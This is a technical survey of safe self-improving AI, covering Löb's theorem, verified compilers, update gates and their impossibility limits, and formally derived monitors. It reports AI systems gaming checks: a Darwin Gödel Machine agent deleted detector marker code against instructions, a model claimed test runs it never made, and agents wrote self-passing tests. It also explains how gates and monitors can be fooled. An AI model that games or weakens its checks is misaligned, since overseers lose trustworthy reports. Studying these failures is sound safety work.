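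Performance is the most obvious weakness. The searcher gives each proof-writing program w a share of time P(w), which shrinks with the program's length. If w needs f steps to write the proof, the search takes roughly f / P(w) steps. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a share of 10^−20. If it needs a million steps, the search takes about 10^26 steps, which is three billion years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because the factor 1 / P(w) doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the slow searcher would first have to find a proof that the rewrite is useful.

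Maintainability is the design's best feature, at least for changes the machine makes itself, because new code never runs without a proof. The searcher can also reuse earlier work by storing a program that found one proof and spending half its time on extensions of that program. This protection doesn't cover changes from outside. If a technician installs a different processor, the hardware axioms become false, and the machine can no longer rely on its proofs.

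### Löb's theorem

There is a further reason why a proof may not exist, and it concerns rewrites that leave the new version with a proof searcher of its own. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". T can express this statement because arithmetic can encode proofs as numbers. To confirm that its own proofs are reliable, T would have to prove □φ → φ, which means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is

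if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable only if it can also prove φ itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on self-trust: a proof system can trust itself only about questions it can already answer.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

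1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Let T′ be T with the added axiom "φ is false". T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. T′ can follow this argument, so T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must therefore be inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

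### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the problem in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with a new version. Suppose it takes an action only if T proves the action safe. The proposed new version follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs faster. Should the old version install it?

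1. Installing the new version is itself an action, so the old version needs a proof in T that everything the new version does will be safe.
2. By examining the new version's code, the old version can prove that if the new version takes an action b, then □(b is safe).
3. To conclude that b is safe, it also needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
4. It cannot predict which actions the new version will find proofs for, so it needs this implication for every possible b, including "overwrite the file".
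5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the implication for "overwrite the file", T also proves that overwriting the file is safe. This is false, so a sound T cannot prove the implication for every b, and the old version has to reject the update.

If T is sound, the new version is in fact safe, and someone reasoning in a stronger system could prove it. The old version could instead check each of the new version's actions in advance, but then it would gain little from the new version being better at finding proofs.

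*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering changes to its own source code has the same difficulty. This casts doubt on one of Schmidhuber's examples, that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the benefit is that later rewrites come sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good, and for this it needs to trust theorems it has not yet found. Schmidhuber argues that a proof about one rewrite automatically covers all the later ones it leads to. A proof would have to cover them, but this does not show that the machine can find one.

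### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor this way because the sequence has no weaker system. A longer sequence allows more successors, but it still ends. Each new version also reasons in a weaker system than the one before, although it is supposed to be more capable.

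Model polymorphism avoids this decline. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). It uses two statements that depend on a number t:

- Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates.
- L(t) means, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. Each one provides a model of HOL, a mathematical structure in which everything HOL proves is true.

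The system accepts an update v only with a proof that L(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that if such a proof exists, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal. But installing v also uses one update, so the original version v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if v is safe for t. The extra update offsets the extra cardinal, so L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀), which has the same form as the original requirement. Every later version can use the same rule, and no version has to use a weaker logic.

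However, the final guarantee depends on L(t) for every t, which HOL cannot prove. This assumption would follow from a stronger one, that a "Mahlo cardinal" exists. Fallenstein and Kumar say the stronger assumption is not uncommon in set theory. They built the tools for this reasoning but not a self-modifying system that uses them. According to *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein worked, the implementation ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory.

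Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar describe, avoids the obstacle by requiring a weaker result. Users can replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the old checker could also prove everything the new one accepts. They do not have to prove that provable statements are true. The new checker can be faster or more convenient, but it cannot prove anything the old one could not.

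Other researchers give up certainty or change the logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived, partly because the agents do not always know whether they know something.

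The simplest approach is to forbid changes to the part that approves updates. In the operating system example, the old version would require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and would check that the replacement mechanism and proof checker are unchanged. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that engineers then need to establish the checker's soundness only once.

### A verified compiler that compiles itself

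A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions a processor can run. It is a program too, so it can compile itself. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, proposes this as a test case for safe self-improvement.

A compiler is correct if, for every program P, the compiled version of P behaves the same way as P. Suppose someone has proved this for a compiler C₀. The theorem covers every program, including the compiler's own source code. Compiling that code with C₀ produces a compiler C₁ that behaves as the source code does, and the source code is correct, so C₁ is correct. The same argument applies to C₂, C₃ and all later versions. CakeML is a verified compiler that can compile itself. CompCert cannot, because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's own language.

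A simple compiler gains little from repeating this process. If it always translates the same source in the same way, C₂ is identical to C₁. Further improvement requires either new source code, with its own proof of the same specification, or a compiler that searches for better translations and can find more as it gets faster. The essay calls for a compiler that searches, using large-scale parallel search as is common in deep learning.

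This process avoids the Löbian obstacle because the compiler only translates programs and never relies on a proof. A proof assistant outside the loop checks that each new implementation meets the specification. The logic and the checker stay the same, so no version has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. People still have to trust the checker, but they can examine it from outside. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that the core of one such checker and its CakeML implementation are sound. Their proof relies on assumptions about set theory that HOL cannot prove, but with a fixed checker these are needed only once.

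The theorem must cover the compiler that actually runs, because a proof about the source code alone would miss a backdoor inserted during compilation. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs and into later copies of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. A proof about the running compiler would rule this out, because a program with a backdoor does not behave like its source.

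A fixed specification can also omit a requirement. In the essay's example, a compiler serves several users, each with confidential code. Many translations of a program are correct, and the compiler could choose among them in a way that reveals another user's code. It could also leak information through the time it takes. The essay suggests defining a set of acceptable behaviours, each fully determined and free of such leaks, and letting the system choose only one of them.

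For learning systems, the argument applies most directly to the compilers that produce the code for training and running neural networks, such as XLA and Triton. Even there, requiring "the same behaviour" is not simple. If the compiled network must give exactly the same rounded outputs, the compiler cannot freely reorder additions to save time, but a proof about the network's outputs may no longer hold if the specification allows reordering.

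The argument is much weaker for learned weights. A compiler should preserve a program's behaviour, whereas training is meant to change a network's behaviour, so the right specification for training is less obvious. The compiler's theorem also covers every program in advance, and the equivalent for a network would be a theorem that training preserves a property whatever the data. The weight ranges of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide something similar, but they restrict what the network can learn. The essay leaves open whether deep learning systems can meet a good definition of alignment, and suggests considering systems designed to be easier to specify and verify.

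### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so they replaced proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments) and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can change the Python code but not the model's weights. Each round has three steps:

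1. The system selects an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The researchers ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems in existing Python projects) and Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages). The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the original agent and by the best one found.

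| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

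The agents improved by editing parts of files instead of whole files, and by making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The gains partly carried over to other models and tasks, so the agents had not merely adapted to one test. But the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used to select it and only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a drop is the usual risk of accepting changes based on a sample.

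Testing allowed changes that a rule accepting only immediate improvements would have blocked. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, for example, scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is not always true. Their system therefore guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

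The clearest failure came from a separate experiment on made-up test results. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all had passed, when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this and ran it for 150 rounds. To detect invented results, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool call. The maximum score was 2.

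One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, for example by deleting claims about tools that the model had not used. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector found no markers in the model's text and gave it a full score, although the model could still invent results.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the markers came from code the agents could edit, so hiding the detector did not protect the test. The agents could not change the rules for selecting agents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents also let agents edit the procedure that produces their modifications.

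## Automatic gates that accept or reject an agent's updates

A gate accepts or rejects proposed changes to an agent. The Gödel machine uses a proof searcher as its gate, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses programming tests. Other gates use a reward model (a network trained to rate outputs) or a language model as a reviewer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues ask how reliable such a gate can be.

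### What the gate has to decide

Let p be the current agent, with its code, weights and prompts counted as one program, and let q be the proposed replacement. The true score J measures how good an agent is, including on inputs nobody has tried, so it may be impossible to compute. The gate V takes p and q and returns 1 to accept the update or 0 to reject it. V must always halt so that every proposed update gets a decision.

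- V is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

### A candidate that defeats any gate

The impossibility theorem holds even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. No gate that always halts is both sound and complete for this score.

To prove it, let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Given any gate V, let q be the program that does the following on input 0:

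1. Compute V(p, q).
2. If the result is 1 (accepted), output 0.
3. If the result is 0 (rejected), output 1.

Since V always halts, the gate must either accept or reject q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate is then unsound, because it has accepted a candidate that is no better than p. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate is then incomplete, because it has rejected a real improvement.

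Kleene's recursion theorem shows that q exists, even though its definition looks circular because q has to run the gate on its own code. For any program e, one can mechanically write a program f(e) that computes V(p, e) and outputs the opposite. The theorem guarantees that for any mechanical rule f of this kind, some program q behaves exactly like f(q).

The contradiction disappears if the gate is allowed to run forever. For this p, a gate could run q and accept q if q outputs 1. That gate would never give a wrong answer, but it would run forever on some candidates, including the q above, because q would run the gate, which would run q again, and so on.

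The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed p, the theorem is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a specific candidate that defeats the gate. They have checked their main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

### Searching, randomness and secrecy

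Moser and colleagues show that it is also impossible to build a search procedure that always finds an improvement when there is one, even if the procedure can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. Their generator proposes one candidate q, and every other proposal is a copy of p. The candidate q outputs 0 if the search returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the search returns a copy of p or nothing, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement that the search missed.

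Letting the gate make random decisions does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. A program could work through every sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts an update, and accept the update if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which the theorem rules out.

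Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

### What a gate can still do

A gate can achieve soundness alone by rejecting every update, or completeness alone by accepting every update. A more useful sound gate, like the Gödel machine's, requires a proof that q is better than p. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. Their theorem does not establish how many of these improvements would matter in practice, and the q in their proof has no practical use.

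A gate can have both properties if it uses a limited score. Let J_T be 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. If there are 50 candidates and T is a million, the gate can run p and every candidate for up to a million steps each, or 51 million steps in total. It then returns the first candidate that beats p, if there is one. (Generating the candidates needs a time limit too.)

The q in the proof no longer works against this gate, because q would have to run the whole procedure to find out the gate's decision. That takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

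### A rising test score and a falling true score

This guarantee covers only the bounded score. Suppose an agent has six tasks, and a test counts an answer only if it arrives within ten minutes. Users would also accept a correct answer that takes an hour, so the true score counts all correct answers. The following chain uses a construction by Moser and colleagues.

| Version | Correct within 10 minutes | Correct but slower | Wrong | Test score | True score |
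|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate is correct, by its own score, to accept all three updates, but the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as before. Nothing in the chain is self-referential or designed to deceive the gate.

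A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for each update and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to that schedule.

### Whether a guarantee survives the next update

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next update.

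The paper models the update as a rule that turns any program x into a successor. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and its successor have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof makes three assumptions:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on what x does, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its successor.
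- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Keeping the same status after the update is then a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, but the paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and the update keeps the program's behaviour on input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. No updated program is safe, so the answer to "will it stay safe?" is always no. No algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but to ask whether it will stay safe is to assume that this is already known.

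The conclusion is correct for some other update rules. Suppose "safe" means that the program answers 0 on input 0, and the update makes the program first run its old code on input 1 and then answer 0. A program known to be safe then stays safe only if its old code halts on input 1, which no algorithm can decide in general.

Other rules make it easy to guarantee that a property lasts. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let a network keep learning within weight ranges that keep its certified accuracy on an old task above a limit. The impossibility theorem depends on allowing updates that can break the property, so it does not apply to such rules, which allow none. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the updates avoids the theorem, but regards this as giving up generality.

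The paper also considers checks that look at a finite number of inputs. If the tests at stage t cover the inputs from 0 to t, a system can behave correctly on all of them and fail from t + 1 onwards. It then passes a larger set of tests after each update, yet is unsafe at every stage. This argument holds for testing, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time. Bound propagation is a counterexample, since it can use a network's weights to prove a property for all the numbers between 0 and 2 in a few steps.

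Engineers can also verify the system again after each change. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software whose developers repeat a machine check of its safety rules at every release. The check covers every case in a bounded model of the system, and the developers also run it on deliberately broken models to confirm that it can fail. The core safety rules held in all six later releases. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that keeps running during such a check is temporarily uncertified. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the old version in use until the check finishes.

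### Statistical conditions for safe self-modification

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a different danger, that an agent may change itself so much that its data can no longer show whether it is improving. The paper measures this with the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way.

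In one example, an agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. With 100 training examples, an agent that has reached degree 99 can match every label, even if the labels are random. Its perfect training score is then no evidence of how well it will classify new examples.

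Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible, in a precise worst-case sense, exactly when there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of all the classifiers the agent could reach through its own changes. They also propose a gate with two conditions:

- The error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the required improvement.
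- The new classifier must belong to a set, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the measured error must fall by at least 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the true error was at least 0.28 before and is at most 0.27 now, so it fell by at least 0.01. If the true error starts at 0.30 and cannot go below 0.10, the gate can accept at most 20 updates.

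This gate is sound with high probability, but it is incomplete because it rejects improvements too small to measure reliably. It can also require a lot of data. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Ignoring that constant, with δ at 5%, an ε of 0.02 requires about 32,500 examples if K is 10 and about 2.5 million if K is 1,000.

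The guarantee requires validation examples that are independent of the training data and come from the same unchanging distribution as the cases the agent will meet in use. It also requires that the set of permitted classifiers and the thresholds be fixed before anyone looks at the validation results, and that the agent be unable to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues state these conditions and say they have not solved the problem of protecting the gate.

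If the VC dimension has no limit, the negative half of the theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data. The agent may still learn well on the data it encounters, and large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds suggest. It is unclear how to calculate a useful limit for an agent that can rewrite its code and add tools.

Errors also add up over many updates. If a gate has a 1% chance of accepting each harmful proposal, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 is 63%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a total error budget and divides it among all future updates. If the individual tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement stays below a chosen level.

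When a gate's permitted error rate falls with each update, later updates need stronger evidence. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that a gate that classifies updates as safe or unsafe cannot both keep its total risk finite and accept improvements indefinitely if its permitted error rate falls as a power of the number of updates, such as 1/n².

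### Agents that write their own tests

Many agents write the tests that decide whether to keep their own changes, which violates the condition that an agent must not control the gate. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this practice in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*.

Researchers asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. Each model started with a weak program and a set of tests, and could revise both in each of ten rounds. The researchers then measured the final program's performance in games that the model could not see. These games sometimes behaved differently from the ones the model had used, for example by repeating the program's previous action.

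All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a player that presses buttons at random. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, whose programs scored 1.00 on its own tests in every game.

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 |
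| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 |

Sometimes the model never found a good way to play. In other cases it found one but later overwrote it, and its tests still passed. The model can write the same mistake about the game into both the program and the tests, so the tests can pass without deliberate cheating.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. Before each update, the audit runs the current and proposed programs on games hidden from the model. If the new program is clearly worse, the system restores the old program and the old tests. The audit tells the model only whether it accepted or rejected the update. The next table shows real Breakout scores, averaged over three runs. In the second column, the system used the model's own tests to decide whether to restore the old version. In the last column, the model also received the audit's scores.

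| Model | No gate | Own tests as gate | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The hidden audit gave the best or joint-best result for every model, although there were only three runs and the scores varied widely. Stricter rules for the models' own tests did not help much. Forbidding the models to weaken their tests lowered the real score for four of the six models, as did requiring each program to beat a trivial one.

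Part of the audit's advantage in this table may come from extra attempts, because the researchers did not give every method the same number of proposals. They did in a smaller comparison with four models, where the average score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with the models' own tests as the gate and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Most of that gain came from being able to return to an earlier version, and hiding the audit added a little more.

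The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the system kept the worse program.

A gate may require new evidence from outside, because more careful use of the same evidence cannot always solve the problem. Guo and colleagues show that if the probability of each observation available to the agent differs by at most 10 percentage points between good and bad updates, the gate's false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to at least 90%.

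*Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system designed so that its tests get harder as the agent improves. The paper acknowledges that "improvement" could lose its meaning when the tests change. If an agent scores 90% on an old test and its successor scores 80% on a harder one, the scores alone do not show which agent is better.

### Do worst-case theorems matter for ordinary updates?

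A common objection to such impossibility theorems is that nobody needs a gate that works for every possible program. *Design Implement and Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a function that adds two numbers correctly only if some unrelated program runs forever. People who build calculators don't write such functions, even though no algorithm can recognise all of them. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), likewise argues that people can reason about individual programs and design systems to behave predictably. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems, but point out that one can still list provably aligned systems.

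The objection is right about what the theorems prove. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. None of the failures in the Atari experiments required a program that runs its own gate.

But a gate can wrongly accept ordinary updates for simpler reasons, such as chance. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested agents that revise their own prompts, tools and workflows for answering questions and writing code. A simple gate accepted any update that scored higher on a sample of validation tasks. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were not real improvements.

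Their alternative treats each validation task as a bet on the new version. The evidence starts at 1, rises when the new version does better than the old one, and falls when it does worse. A gate that accepts the new version only when the evidence reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no better, however many tasks it runs. For example, a win could multiply the evidence by 1.5 and a loss could halve it, in which case eight wins without a loss would be enough.

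This gate reduced the share of bad updates among those accepted to 2.78%, and agents ended with higher scores than under the other statistical gates tested. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation tasks can inflate a new version's score. It no longer holds if the proposer learns more from past results than this limit allows.

A gate can also fail simply because conditions change. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested driving systems in Boston after training them on data from other cities. In one set of 15 updates that made driving in Boston worse, 8 had improved the score on the system's own data, so even a gate that measured this score perfectly would have accepted them. A hidden statistical test on Boston data accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 updates that made driving worse.

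The benefit was smaller for a simulated robot arm, where the hidden test conditions resembled the training conditions. When Huang and colleagues reran the final systems, the success rate had risen by 0.18 with the hidden test as the gate and by 0.21 with the system's own classifier.

Larger samples, hidden tests and data from the conditions in which the system will be used can remedy these failures, but they do not remove the limit set by the impossibility theorem. The theorem best matches practice when a proposer can learn how the gate decides. In the Breakout experiment, revealing the audit's scores to Doubao reduced its real score from 35.1 to 12.7.

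A single bad update can also affect many later versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system whose agents can edit their own improvement procedure. Some of the test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, and the system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

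## A verified monitor around a controller that keeps learning

A monitor lets an agent change freely and checks each action before the agent takes it, whereas a gate has to check each new version of the agent. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, showed how to derive such a monitor from a proof when the controller uses reinforcement learning.

### From a proof to a monitor

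The method, called Justified Speculative Control, has five steps:

1. An engineer writes a model with three parts: differential equations for the physics, a rule for which actions the controller may take in each state, and a safety property, such as "the car never hits the obstacle".
2. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, the engineer proves a formula of the form start → [(rule; physics)*] safe. In words, if the system starts in a suitable state, it stays safe however many times the controller takes a permitted action and the physics then runs its course.
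3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action obeys the rule. The model monitor checks whether the latest change in the system's state fits the equations.
4. At each step, the controller chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts, observes the result and the reward, and updates itself.
5. If the model monitor finds that the last step did not fit the equations, the controller may choose any action at the next step.

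The rule usually permits several actions, and the proof covers every way of choosing among them. The proof does not identify the best choice, so the controller still has to learn it.

### The braking rule

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Once a second, its controller decides whether to accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². If the car accelerates for one second, it travels 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/(2 × 5) = 48.4 m to stop. The monitor therefore permits acceleration only if there is at least 69.4 m of clear road. With 60 m, the controller has to brake, and the car stops after 40 m.

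Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the general rule for a train. If the speed is v, the acceleration A, the braking rate B and the longest time between decisions T, the train may accelerate only if the clear distance is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The proof uses the invariant that the stopping distance, v²/(2B), is never greater than the clear distance. The invariant holds at the start by assumption. While the train brakes, every metre it travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so the invariant remains true. If the train accelerates, the rule ensures that the invariant still holds T seconds later. A stopping distance cannot be negative, so the clear distance cannot be negative either, and the train never passes the point where it must stop.

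The proof does not refer to the learner's weights, so it still holds if engineers retrain the controller or replace it with a much larger network.

### The 2018 experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise controller, which adjusts a car's speed to follow the car ahead. The controller used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. They then ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

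| Result | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitored controller never crashed, but it performed its task successfully from fewer than 4% of the starting states. The paper's figures contradict its text, which describes the monitored controller as falling behind less often than the ordinary one. Training included only about eight steps per starting state, so probably neither controller learned much. The experiment confirms that the rule prevents crashes in a simulation that matches the model, but it is weak evidence that the method produces good controllers.

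In a second experiment, the simulation departed from the model by moving the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, so the theorem no longer applied. The monitored controller crashed from between 3 and 7 of the starting states, depending on the length of training, compared with more than 10,500 for the ordinary controller.

### Blocked actions, running time and upkeep

The method is sound if the equations are accurate, the controller observes the state exactly, and the program that runs matches the proven monitors. For a later set of experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand. No proof covered that translation, although they point to a verified tool chain that avoids it.

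The monitor is incomplete because it blocks some actions that are safe in reality. If the car can actually brake at 8 m/s², it needs only about 51 m of clear road to accelerate safely, but the monitor still requires 69.4 m. Within the model, however, the rule blocks no safe actions, because a car that accelerates for the full second with any less road cannot stop in time.

Performance is the method's clearest advantage over verifying a network. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the system only has to evaluate a formula of ordinary arithmetic while it runs. The time this takes does not depend on the size of the controller. In four case studies by Feng and colleagues, a more elaborate version added at most 2.4 milliseconds per step, nearly all of it for statistical calculations that the 2018 method does not need.

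Changing the learner requires no maintenance, and some changes to the car require very little. The proof treats A, B and T as symbols and holds for all positive values, so better brakes change only a number in the monitor. At 6 m/s², for example, the required distance falls to 61.3 m. A track with an unknown slope takes more work, because it adds a term to the equations and requires a new rule and a new proof.

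### A wet road

Now suppose that the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², while the monitor still assumes 5. The car is travelling at 20 m/s with exactly 69.4 m of clear road, so the monitor lets it accelerate:

- After one second, the car is moving at 22 m/s with 48.4 m left. This is what the equations predict, so the model monitor detects nothing. The controller now brakes.
- After two seconds, the speed should be 17 m/s but is 19 m/s. The model monitor detects the mismatch. The car has 27.9 m left and needs 60.2 m to stop.
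- The car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

The model monitor compares only the latest step with the equations. It therefore cannot detect weak brakes until the car uses them, and by then no available action can prevent the crash.

Detecting a mismatch between the model and reality also removes the restrictions on the controller, which may then choose any action, including acceleration. Fulton and Platzer reason that a rule derived from a false model is no longer justified. They also tried rewarding the controller, after a mismatch, for returning to states that fit the model. This made little difference when disturbances were rare, but with a 50% chance of a disturbance, it reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

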